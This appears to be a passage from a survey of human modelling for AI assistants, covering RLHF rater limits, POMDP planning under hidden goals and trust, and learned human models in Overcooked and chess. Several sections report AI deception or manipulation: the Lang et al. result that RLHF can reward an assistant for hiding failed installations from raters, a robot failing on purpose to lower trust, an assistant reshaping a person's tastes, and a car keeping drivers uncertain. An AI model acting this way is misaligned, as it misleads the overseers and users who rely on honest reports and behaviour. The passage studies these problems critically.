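The first method is only a proof of concept, because displaying these numbers requires knowing the reward. The rewording replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about either immediate outcomes or good decision-making. It takes the least effort, but its effects were small and hard to control. In a version of the game with random outcomes, one question was meant to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up, but it significantly shifted people's choices towards the regret model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate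 regret and then learning a new game tired people out. The control group's choices were also already close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

A better fit usually led to a better learned reward, but not always. People trained to judge by total reward in the same game followed that model more closely, but the assistant learned worse rewards from their answers than from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of the total-reward model. They also taught every participant the reward in advance, so the experiments can't show whether such training changes people's own preferences.

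Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also review recent research showing that some raters of language models override their own judgement when they believe their answers will train a system, and that raters differ in how they interpret instructions such as "prefer the more harmless answer". One 2026 paper therefore recommends treating ratings as survey responses, which depend on how the question is asked.

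### Raters who see only part of what happened

Training raters does not help if they can't see what they need to judge. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The rater forms a belief $B$ about what happened from the observation $o$, and compares expected returns:

$$P(o \succ o') = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_{B(\cdot \mid o)}[G] - \mathbb{E}_{B(\cdot \mid o')}[G]\right)\right)}$$

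Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 if the log shows the error and −6 if the assistant hides it, while not trying is worth 0. A rater who sees no error message thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it didn't try, so the rater values the silent log at −0.6. With β = 1, the rater prefers it to the log with the error 98.8% of the time, even when the assistant has hidden a failure. Standard RLHF trained on these choices gives hiding the error a higher reward than showing it.

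Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the assistant does worse work to look better. For example, it may fill the log with details that the user doesn't want, because a suspicious rater would take silence as a sign that it had done nothing. They proved that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and no policy that looks best is actually best, then one or both of these problems must occur.

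Lang and colleagues also tested a remedy: including the rater's belief in the behavioural model. In three of four simulated cases, this produced the best policy where standard RLHF had failed. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback was still ambiguous. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so only an average value for the two can be inferred from the rater's choices.

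The remedy requires knowing what raters believe, which was known exactly in the simulations. If no ambiguity remains, a small enough error about their beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. This is more reassuring than the results on misjudged discount factors.

### Raters who want different things

RLHF usually fits one reward model to answers pooled from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students.

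Suppose 80% of users lose 1 from seeing this information and the other 20% gain 20. The average gain is 3.2. But four in five raters prefer the answer without it, so the fitted model scores that answer higher by log 4, or about 1.39. The result would be the same if low-income students gained 2,000, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers an answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a pooled reward model ranks the options in $A$ by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory:

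$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{b \in A} P(a \succ b)$$

Borda count ranks options by the average share of comparisons each one wins. This ranking matches a ranking by average benefit if people's differences act like the same random noise on every option. No method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. Raters may also gain influence under Borda count by misreporting their preferences.

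Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for such disagreement by fitting a distribution of scores to each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on comparisons collected by Anthropic, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the model, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. From this drop, they could detect the conflict without labels showing whether each rater had judged helpfulness or harmlessness.

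They then used prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25.1% of the time. Another version of their model, which scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its score distribution, reduced this to 13.4%. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement depended on the cautious scoring, because the same model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time when it used average scores. The test covered only the scoring of ready-made answers, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on those scores.

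Reward models often give higher scores to answers that are long or agree with the user, and differences between raters can also help correct this. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a method can separate such influences from the qualities people mean to reward, provided that it can tell the raters apart and their scores depend on the underlying factors in a simple, sufficiently varied way. Every rater must respond to all the intended qualities, and no misleading influence may affect every rater. If all of them favour longer answers, we can't tell from their ratings whether they value length or mistake it for quality.

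## How should a machine act when a person's goal or state of mind is hidden?

An assistant working with someone has to act before it is sure what they want. It can help now, keep watching or ask, and its choice affects what it learns next. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) combines these considerations in one calculation.

### Putting a person into a POMDP

We can split the state into a visible part $x$, such as where the person and the robot are standing, and a hidden part $h$, something about the person's mind. The table gives some common choices.

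| Hidden part | What the assistant observes | How the hidden part changes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Steps, reaches or joystick movements | Designers often assume it stays fixed during the task |
| Trust in the robot | Whether the person lets it continue or steps in | Rises when the robot succeeds, falls when it fails |
| Attention | Whether a driver reacts to a nearby car | Can change from moment to moment |
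| Knowledge of the room | Which way the person is facing | Changes when something comes into view |

At each step the person takes an action $u$ and the assistant takes an action $a$. The human model supplies the probability of the person's action, $\pi^H(u \mid x, h)$, and the probability that the hidden part changes from $h$ to $h'$. After seeing the person act, the assistant updates its belief:

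$$b'(h') \ \propto\ \sum_h P(h' \mid h, u, a)\ \pi^H(u \mid x, h)\ b(h)$$

If the goal never changes, this is the update from the first section. If it can change, older evidence gradually counts for less. In the two-cupboard example with β = 1, each step left multiplies the odds on A by 2.72. If the person also has a 10% chance of changing their mind after every step, the assistant's belief in A levels off at about 0.85, however many steps left it sees.

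The assistant also needs the human model for planning, because the value of an action depends on how the person will respond to it. An error in the model therefore affects both how the assistant interprets the person's past behavior and what it expects to happen next.

### Fetch, ask or wait

Suppose the person has taken one step left, so the assistant's belief in A is 0.731. Fetching the right item earns 10 and fetching the wrong one costs 20. Asking costs 1 and reveals the goal, after which the assistant fetches the right item. If $p$ is the belief in A, the two choices are worth

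$$\text{fetch for A: } 10p - 20(1-p) = 30p - 20, \qquad \text{ask: } 10 - 1 = 9$$

When the assistant's belief is 0.731, fetching is worth only 1.93, so the assistant should ask. Fetching becomes the better choice once the belief passes 0.967. Three steps to the left raise the belief to 0.953, so even when the person has reached the cupboard, asking is still slightly better, with a value of 9 against 8.58 for fetching.

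The answer changes if the person is on the phone and asking a question carries a penalty of 5. Asking is then worth 5, and watching for another step may be better. Suppose waiting carries a penalty of 0.5 and the person keeps walking. There is a 61% chance that the next step is also to the left, which raises the belief to 0.881 and the value of fetching to 6.42. Otherwise the belief falls back to 0.5 and the assistant asks. Waiting one step is therefore worth 0.61 × 6.42 + 0.39 × 5 − 0.5, or about 5.36.

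This calculation looks only one step ahead, and longer ones quickly become expensive. A popular shortcut called QMDP works out the value of each action separately for every possible goal, as if the goal were known, and averages the results:

$$Q(b, a) = \sum_g b(g)\, Q_g(x, a)$$

QMDP scores actions as if all uncertainty will disappear after the next action, so it never gives up reward just to gain information. Suppose asking a question again reduces the reward by 1, but the person is now standing still, so waiting reveals nothing. An assistant that knew the goal could wait and then fetch the right item, so QMDP values waiting at 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. It values asking at 9, so the assistant waits, even though waiting once and then asking is really worth only 8.5. Because the belief has not changed, the calculation gives the same result at every step, and the assistant waits for ever, losing 0.5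 each time.

### Solving larger problems

With three actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 2,187 plans three steps deep and about 14 million four steps deep. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) cites a proof by Fern and Tadepalli that choosing actions optimally is PSPACE-complete, even for an assistant that only suggests actions for the user to accept or reject. This makes an efficient general method very unlikely, but Fern and Tadepalli also found that a simple greedy policy has bounded regret in that setting.

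Point-based solvers use the fact that the value of any fixed plan is a straight line when plotted against the belief. In the kitchen, the lines are 30p − 20 for fetching the item that goes with A, 10 − 30p for fetching the other item, and a flat 9 for asking. The best choice at each belief is the one whose line is highest. For longer plans, the solver keeps only the lines that are highest at some belief in a sample. SARSOP, a widely used solver of this type, concentrates on the beliefs that good plans are likely to reach.

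Monte Carlo tree search plans during the task, starting from the current belief. POMCP, a standard version, draws a goal at random from the belief and simulates what the person and the assistant might do next. It repeats this many times, running more simulations of actions that have done well so far. The simulated assistant has to choose without seeing the drawn goal, so the search can identify when the benefit of asking a question outweighs the drawbacks. DESPOT, another tree search method, samples a fixed number of futures and uses upper and lower bounds on the value of each branch to choose where to search next.

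Planners can save more computation when part of the state is visible, which is called mixed observability. The kitchen has seven squares and two goals, which makes 14 combined states, and a general belief over them requires 13 numbers. If the assistant can see where the person is, it needs only one number, the probability that the person has the first goal rather than the second.

### Helping before the goal is clear

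Despite its flaw, QMDP works well for some kinds of assistance. Javdani and colleagues used it, under the name hindsight optimisation, to help people steer a robot arm with joysticks. The hidden state is the object the person wants to grasp, and maximum entropy IRL gives the probability of each joystick movement given each possible target.

Many earlier systems predicted a single goal and held back until they were confident. Hindsight optimisation can help sooner. Suppose two cups stand side by side ahead of the robot's hand, and the robot considers them equally likely to be the goal. Moving forward brings the hand closer to both cups, while moving left brings it closer to one and further from the other, for an average gain of about zero. Under the averaging formula, the robot therefore moves forward, which is useful whichever cup the person wants. The failure in the kitchen is less of a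 danger here because the person keeps moving the joystick, which gives the assistant new evidence without it having to ask.

In a study of ten people with robotics experience, participants grasped objects with a robot arm faster and with less joystick movement when the system helped without first predicting a goal than when it predicted one first. But they felt less in control with the faster system, and one participant disliked the feeling that the arm had "a mind of its own". Participants leaned towards preferring the slower system, though not by a statistically significant margin.

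In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) studied a harder task, in which people used a joystick to line up a robot's fork with one of three bites of food. The predict-first system helped for only 31% of the time. It took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to help, and by then users had already done the hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards. Hindsight optimisation helped from the start. The 22 people in the analysis speared their chosen bite more often and more quickly with it than with the predict-first system, and they ranked it higher. A fully autonomous arm was faster still, but it chose the bite itself, and one user complained that it had ignored the marshmallow they wanted.

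In the third study, people tied ribbons around boxes while a robot stamped them. People spent less time idle and less time in collision with the robot when it used hindsight optimisation than when it predicted first. Results for total completion time were mixed, partly because the predict-first robot could use a more optimised motion planner once it had settled on a box.

*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that learns how much to help. It mixes the person's input with that of an expert program. A neural network sets the program's share of control based on the probability of each possible goal and on the surroundings, including nearby obstacles. Twelve people who steered a cursor around obstacles to targets succeeded in 98.3% of trials with this system, 92.5% with the better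 of two earlier learned assistants and 72.1% without help. The program's share of control averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clear.

Farhadi and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that the program's best share of control falls as uncertainty about the goal rises. This seems to contradict the case for helping early, but the proof relies on help becoming more valuable as the belief settles on one goal. That is true when the program steers towards a particular target, but not when a forward movement suits both cups. The cursor study did not compare the two approaches directly. Its screen also showed people which goal the system had inferred, which may explain some of the system's high ratings.

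The workshop robot in *Uncertainty-Resilient Active Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants* (Saborío, Vinci and colleagues, 2025) also looks for actions that suit several goals. A worker assembles one of two types of insect hotel, a small wooden shelter, and the robot has to fetch missing parts without being told which type it is. In a typical run, it first brought a yellow part that both types need, then kept watching until it was confident enough to bring a dark green part that only one type uses. Its reward function penalized fetching a part without enough information by 10 and taking another look by 0.5.

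The robot completed all 20 simulated runs of this scenario, but the runs averaged 344 seconds, 227 of which the worker spent waiting for parts. Both the planning and the robot were slow. In separate tests with noisy sensors, a planner that estimates which actions are relevant did substantially better than POMCP, which performs poorly when an action's benefit comes only much later.

### Crowds, kitchens and traffic

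A robot in a crowd has to infer the hidden goal of every person near it. In *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery*, Gupta, Aladum and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that has to reach a moving customer in a square 50 metres wide with up to 200 people in it. Each person is heading for one of the four corners, and the robot keeps a belief about which one. It plans around the six nearest people with a version of DESPOT, sampling 50 possible futures, and has half a second to choose each action.

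With 200 simulated people, a planner that searched over steering and speed together reached the customer without a safety violation in 97% of trials. A planner that first fixed a path to the customer's predicted position, and then searched only over speeds, did so in 66%. It could slow down for people but had trouble going around them. The simulated people walked straight to their corners, as the robot's model assumed, and did not react to the robot. The experiment therefore compares the search methods well but gives little evidence of how well the human model fits real crowds.

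People also don't see everything that happens around them. *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning* (Hsu, Defranco and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner for a cooking game in which the hidden state is the person's next subtask. The planner also tracks what the person has seen, assuming a 120-degree field of view and a short delay before they notice anything new. If the robot picks up an onion behind someone's back, that person may go and fetch another one. The robot can therefore benefit from taking a longer route past the person to let them see what it is carrying.

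The planner uses QMDP, with an added stage that tries out short random sequences of movements and checks whether any would change what the person knows. In simulation, it finished the cooking task in 152 actions on average, compared with 165 for a planner that assumed the person could see everything. In a study of 27 people, participants in one kitchen had a more accurate picture of their surroundings and interrupted their own subtasks less often. The study found no significant difference in a second kitchen, built around a central island, where people could easily see most things. Some participants found the robot's detours confusing.

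A car can also act to find out about a driver. Suppose it needs to change lanes and the driver behind is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. If the car stays in its lane, both kinds of driver behave alike, so it learns nothing about which one is behind it. If it edges towards the line, an attentive driver slows down 80% of the time and a distracted one 20% of the time. Seeing the driver slow down therefore raises the probability that they are attentive from 50% to 80%. QMDP would not choose this move to gain information.

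According to Javdani and colleagues, Sadigh and colleagues planned a car's motion in 2016 using predictions of how other drivers would respond, so that the car could change their behaviour. Sadigh and colleagues also used such motions to infer a driver's internal state, by the same account. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) reports that in simulated driving, a car that probed a driver's hidden preferences achieved a better overall result, and a better experience for the driver, than one that learned passively. The paper's model assumes that the driver does not adapt to the probing.

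### Trust as a hidden state

A robot that is good at its job may still be of little use if people don't let it do the job. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied a robot arm that clears a table while a person watches. Each time it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or take the object themselves. The team's reward depends on the object:

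| Outcome | Water bottle | Can of fish | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot drops it | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If people care only about this reward, they should let the robot take the glass when they think it has more than a 75% chance of success. The threshold for the can is 67%, and they lose nothing if the robot fails with a bottle. The robot can therefore use bottles to show what it can do, even to someone who trusts it very little.

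To learn how trust changes, Chen and colleagues collected usable data from 222 people online. Participants watched videos of the robot reaching for objects, chose whether to step in, and rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7 after each attempt. The model predicts the next level of trust from the current one:

$$\theta_{t+1} = k_e\,\theta_t + c_e + \text{noise}$$

Here θ is trust, and the numbers $k_e$ and $c_e$ depend on whether the robot succeeded, the robot failed or the person intervened. The planner cannot observe θ during the task, so it maintains a belief about θ and updates it based on whether the person intervenes. SARSOP computes the policy.

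The trust-aware robot cleared the three bottles first and reached for the glass once it estimated that the person's trust was high enough. A short-sighted robot went straight for the glass, which carried the highest reward, and people with little trust stopped it. In experiments with 201 people online and 20 people working with a real arm, people intervened significantly less often with the trust-aware robot. The robot always succeeded in these experiments, so the extra trust was justified.

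The planner behaves differently when the robot is likely to drop the glass. If the robot has a 50% chance of success, letting it try is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 9 = −3 on average. The team does better if the person takes the glass, but a person who trusts the robot too much won't step in. If dropping a bottle on purpose would change that, the robot loses 1 on the bottle and saves an average of 3 on the glass. Chen and colleagues' planner found this strategy by itself, and the robot sometimes lowered people's trust by failing on purpose.

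Deliberately failing with a bottle can bring a person's trust closer to the robot's real ability with the glass, but it gives the person false evidence about the robot's ability with bottles. It also depends on Chen and colleagues' stated assumption that people do not expect the robot to deceive them. Someone who discovered the deception would have reason to discount both the robot's failures and its successes, and the trust model would no longer describe that person. Chen and colleagues resorted to this signal because their robot arm could not speak. A robot that could speak could warn the person about the glass instead of deliberately failing with the bottle.

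### When the human model is wrong

An assistant that plans with a POMDP asks when it is uncertain, but its estimate of that uncertainty is only as accurate as its human model. Suppose that β is really 1 and the assistant assumes 3. After the person takes two steps left, the assistant assigns A a probability of 0.998 and expects to earn 9.93 by fetching, so it does not ask. The correct probability is 0.881, at which fetching earns 6.42 on average, so the overconfident assistant earns 2.58 less than it would by asking.

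A systematic error does more damage. Suppose the person always walks past cupboard A first to switch on a light, whichever item they want. Their first two steps carry no information, so the correct belief stays at 0.5, and fetching loses 5 on average. The assistant still has a belief of 0.998 and expects to earn 9.93, so it does not ask the question that would have exposed the mistake.

The assistant's own help can make such an error worse. Many methods infer a person's goal from the path of the robot's hand, but the assistant causes part of that path. Suppose an assistant with a belief of 0.731 that the goal is A moves the hand two steps towards A and counts them as the person's steps. Its belief rises to 0.953 although the person has done nothing. Javdani and colleagues avoid this loop by counting only the person's joystick inputs as evidence.

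Even so, their model assumes that people steer as if nobody were helping, and some participants clearly did not. One mostly let the arm move on its own and used the joystick only to correct it. That person never pushed in one of the three directions, because the arm always moved that way by itself. In the feeding study, the camera's estimate of a bite's position was sometimes slightly off, and the assistant then kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the user tried to correct it.

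Feng (2026) raises the same issue in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* for cars that talk to their drivers. When such a car explains a manoeuvre or prepares the driver to take over, it also changes the behaviour it uses to infer the driver's attention and trust. Earlier findings about drivers may therefore not apply, depending on how researchers collected the observations and how the assistance changes the driving task.

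### When the assistant can change what people want

An assistant can change several of a person's hidden states, including trust and preferences. Preferences raise a harder problem because they also determine what counts as success.

Suppose an assistant cooks for someone who likes fresh soup but not instant noodles. A meal the person likes is worth 10 and any other meal is worth nothing. The assistant's soup turns out well 60% of the time, so soup is worth an average of 6 a day. Its noodles always turn out well. If it serves only noodles for ten days, the person gets used to them and likes them from then on.

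Over 30 days, soup earns 180. Noodles earn nothing for the first ten days and 10 a day for the next twenty, for a total of 200. A planner that scores each meal by the person's preferences on that day will therefore choose noodles and change the person's taste. The calculation does not distinguish between satisfying a preference and making it easier to satisfy. Armstrong and Mindermann's example of manipulative adverts has the same structure.

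Shortening the planning horizon can remove the incentive. The noodles only become worthwhile after 25 days, so an assistant that plans 20 days ahead serves soup. But the safe horizon depends on how quickly preferences change, and a short one also rules out useful long-term plans.

The designer could instead score every meal by the preferences the person had at the start. Noodles would then score nothing, so the assistant would gain nothing from the manipulation. But people sometimes want their preferences to change. Someone may ask for help in learning to enjoy vegetables, and scoring by their original taste would count every success as a failure. Scoring by the final preferences has the opposite fault, because it rewards any change the assistant completes. A POMDP can represent all these choices, but its mathematics doesn't determine which preferences should count.

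### Trading influence against trust

Designers have a practical reason to want a self-driving car to influence other drivers: if it always gives way, they learn that they don't have to let it in. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for a car that repeatedly merges in front of the same driver. One hidden variable, φ, is the driver's lasting impression of the car, from 0 (the driver expects it to push in) to 1 (the driver expects it to give way). Another is how the driver currently weighs progress against safety. This changes faster than φ and depends on it.

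The planner adds a penalty that depends on the impression each manoeuvre would leave:

$$C = w\, C_{\text{influence}} + (1-w)\, C_{\text{trust}}$$

The influence penalty is low when the driver cannot predict what the car will do, while the trust penalty is low when the driver can, and slightly lower for giving way. The penalties below use the published weights and entropy measured in bits.

| Driver's impression of the car | Influence penalty | Trust penalty |
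|---|---|---|
| Will almost certainly give way (φ = 0.9) | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Could do either (φ = 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Will almost certainly push in (φ = 0.1) | 0.23 | 0.28 |

In influence mode, the car therefore does best by keeping the driver uncertain. A separate constraint excludes manoeuvres with too high a risk of a collision or a failed merge. The adaptive version switches to influence mode if fewer than 60% of its last five merges succeeded or if the driver seems to expect the car to give way. It returns to trust mode when neither is true.

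Thirty people drove a simulator against each version for 20 merges. The table shows median ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Version | Trust | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Trust only | 5 | 5 |
| Adaptive | 3 | 4 |
| Influence only | 2 | 2 |

People increasingly held their lane against the trust-only car as the merges went on. The adaptive car got them to yield significantly more than the trust-only car, and about as much as the influence-only car. It also kept more of their trust than the influence-only car, although its median trust rating of 3 was still below the middle of the scale. Mun and colleagues acknowledge that the adaptive car sacrifices comfort.

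Tests with simulated drivers also favoured unpredictability, but the researchers had programmed those drivers to become cautious when they were unsure about the car and aggressive when they could predict it. The results with people are more informative, though they cover only one manoeuvre in a simulator.

"Trust" also has a narrow meaning in this planner. The trust penalty measures how predictable the car is, while participants rated whether they trusted it to behave safely. The planner accounts for what the other driver believes and how they will react, but its objective does not include the time that driver loses by yielding.

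## Can human behaviour be learned from data instead of assumed?

Human behaviour can be learned from data if there are plenty of recordings of people and the assistant will meet situations like the recorded ones. The planners in the previous section needed a probability for each action a person might take, and many got it from an assumption such as the Boltzmann formula. An assistant can instead estimate these probabilities from what people did.

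### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning treats the problem as ordinary classification. Given recorded situations $s_i$ and the actions $a_i$ that people took in them, it looks for the policy $\pi_\theta$ that minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

If people stepped left from square 3 of the kitchen on 84 of 100 trips, the loss is smallest when the policy gives that step a probability of 84%. A neural network extends such estimates to similar situations. Behavioural cloning uses no reward function, Q-values or β, so biases don't have to be modelled separately. For example, if a person always walks past cupboard A to switch on a light, their clone predicts that walk.

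Small errors compound when a clone has to simulate many steps in a row. Suppose it has a 1% chance of erring at each step, and any error leads to a situation unlike any recording, from which it never recovers. On average, it will be lost for about half a step in a 10-step task and 37 steps in a 100-step task, so making the task ten times as long produces about seventy times as much lost time.

### Cooking with a clone

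Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested whether such an imperfect model is still useful. They built a simple version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a dish and serve it for 20 points. Its five kitchens require different kinds of teamwork. In one, both cooks have to move around a ring without blocking each other.

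The training objective for the AI cook is

$$\max_{\pi_c}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R(s_t, a^c_t, a^p_t)\right]$$

where $a^c$ is the AI's action and $a^p$ its partner's. In self-play, the partner is a copy of the AI. In Carroll and colleagues' alternative, the partner is a clone of human players. They collected about 16 games between people for each kitchen, trained one clone on half of them, and kept the other half for a second clone that served as a test partner. The clones sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a stuck clone move at random.

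Self-play has produced excellent players of competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's unexpected mistake only helps the AI. In a cooperative game, an AI that relies on its partner to make the best move can do badly when the partner does something else. In one kitchen in a cooking game, the AI trained by self-play used only the top pot and waited for soup from it while its human partner filled the bottom one.

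In the human study, 60 people each played all five kitchens with one type of AI. The AI trained with a clone scored higher than those trained with other AIs in three kitchens, and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01) when the researchers excluded games in which people seemed to be testing the AI instead of cooking, but narrowly missed significance when they included those games (p = 0.06).

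Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for the advantage. A clone behaves more erratically than a trained AI, so practising with one may help simply by exposing the cook to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but suggested that self-play might work much better if a single AI had to learn many different kitchens.

### Partners made without human data

Later results support the idea that variety matters. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues trained 32 cooks by self-play from different random starting points and saved each one at the beginning, middle and end of training. They then trained a new cook to work with all 96 saved versions. This method, called Fictitious Co-Play, uses the same objective as before, with a partner drawn at random from the saved versions.

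In a study of 114 people, teams with this cook scored higher than teams with a cook trained on a clone, and people preferred it as a partner. Including unskilled partners in its training was essential. In tests with a cloned human, the cook averaged 10.6 deliveries per game, but only 4.7 when it trained with only the finished partners. The clone used for training learned from half of a set of only five games per kitchen, so the comparison between the two cooks doesn't show that human data is useless.

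Fictitious Co-Play also assumes that everyone wants to maximise the same known score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. The AI cook adds onions anyway, so the mixed soup is worth nothing.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, followed Carroll and colleagues' suggestion and trained an AI cook through self-play in a huge number of computer-generated kitchens. In two kitchens that were new to this cook, 80 people scored higher with it than with Fictitious Co-Play. They scored higher still with E3T, which had trained in those same kitchens, but they rated the new cook as a better partner, and it bumped into them less often. In 100 other new kitchens, with AI partners, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero.

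The newest study, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varies both the partners and the kitchens. It also trains the cook to predict the next state of the game:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{m,\,\pi_p}\left[S(\pi_c, \pi_p; m)\right] - \lambda L_{\text{pred}}$$

Here $S$ is the score in kitchen $m$ with partner $\pi_p$, $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction error and λ sets its weight. The next state depends partly on the partner's action, so the cook has to learn something about its partner. With 73 people in the same two kitchens, the cook's method had the highest average score of six methods, and people found it the most adaptable. The study with people did not include E3T, which had scored highest in Jha and colleagues' experiment.

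This cook developed a rough model of humans without training on human play. It predicted people's movements better than chance, and its estimate of their skill correlated loosely with their reported experience. The results are limited to one simple game, which *OvercookedV2* (2025) calls inadequate for testing coordination with unfamiliar partners.

### Learning one person's habits

A behavioural clone must be trained on recorded behaviour before it is used with a person. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) instead proposed a model that starts from a known reward function and learns a person's habits while observing them. Suppose someone walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the reward is known, the standard Boltzmann-rational model still predicts route B for the fifth day, because it treats each choice as independent of the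 earlier ones.

Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies:

$$p(\pi) \propto \exp\left(\beta J(\pi)\right)$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy π. Each observed action then updates the probability of every policy by Bayes' rule.

For example, suppose route B is worth 1 more than route A, β is 1, and there are only two possible policies. One takes route A 90% of the time and the other takes route B 90% of the time. If we score each policy by its average return per trip, the model gives route A a 35% chance on the first day. This rises to 74% after one trip by route A and to almost 90% after four. The ordinary Boltzmann model gives route A a 27% chance every day.

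Real tasks have too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore train a neural network that takes a situation and a random vector $z$, with each value of $z$ producing a different policy. If $q$ is the resulting distribution over policies and $H(q)$ its entropy, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim q}\left[\beta J(\pi)\right] + H(q)$$

The policies must score well and differ from one another. A second network learns from thousands of simulated games to predict a player's next action based on everything the player has done so far.

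In three *Overcooked* kitchens, this method predicted human play nearly as well as behaviour cloning, although it used no human training data and had less than three minutes to adapt to each player. The Boltzmann-rational model did no better than random guessing. The method worked because people's mistakes were consistent and their play was reasonably good. It would initially assign a very low probability to the play of someone far from optimal.

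The evidence that this helps an assistant is weaker. Laidlaw and Dragan tested cooperation only with a model trained to imitate humans, and AI cooks that could remember their partner's earlier actions did about as well as those that could not.

### Millions of chess games

Chess offers far more data than cooking, along with a rating for every player. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) first checked whether a weakened chess program plays like a weaker person. They made 15 versions of the program Stockfish by limiting how far ahead it could search. The stronger versions generally predicted people's moves better, even those of weak players. Making an optimal planner more short-sighted therefore did not make it play more like a person.

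Maia is a set of nine neural networks, each trained on chess games between people in one narrow band of ratings. Each network predicts a player's move directly from the position and the preceding moves, without searching ahead, and is most accurate for players rated near those it was trained on.

Maia's successors combine all ratings in one model. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared them on 884,049 positions from online games:

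| Model | Human moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Perfect accuracy is impossible because players with the same rating choose different moves in the same position. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises accuracy as a measure because it ignores this variety.

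Averaging over people can also produce a model that plays like none of them. Suppose ten players face the same ten positions, and each player makes one mistake, in a different position from everyone else's. A model that picks the most common move makes no mistakes. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) similarly reports that the weakest versions of Maia seem to play better than the people they imitate when the models always choose their most probable move.

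A model of one player avoids this, but needs data from that player. *Matilda* (2026) reports that retraining Maia for an individual improves accuracy by four to five percentage points, but requires at least 5,000 of their games. With about 1,000 games, the original Maia is often better. Maia4All, a newer method, needs only about 20 games because it starts from similar players whose games are already in its training data, but few household robots will have data on thousands of similar people.

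### Adding planning to a clone

Maia has the opposite problem with strong players, in that its best version plays worse than the people it learned from. Strong players look ahead, and a model that imitates them by mapping positions to moves has trouble reproducing this.

Jacob and colleagues added planning without losing the human style. Their method, piKL, gives each player $i$ the objective

$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

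where $u_i$ is the player's expected reward, $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies, $\tau_i$ is a policy cloned from people and λ sets the penalty for departing from it. For a single choice in which each action $a$ has value $Q(a)$, the solution is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, \exp\left(Q(a)/\lambda\right)$$

If the clone assigns every action the same probability, this is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ. Otherwise, the formula can predict a bad habit. Suppose people choose a habitual action 80% of the time, although the alternative is worth 1 more. The formula gives the better action a probability of 22% with λ = 10, 40% with λ = 1, and almost 100% with λ = 0.1.

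For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used a standard tree search that approximately solves a similar problem. The search raised the strongest Maia model's accuracy at predicting the moves of players at its own level from 53.2% to 54.3%, but raised the weakest model's accuracy only from 51.1% to 51.3%. This fits the idea that better players plan more.

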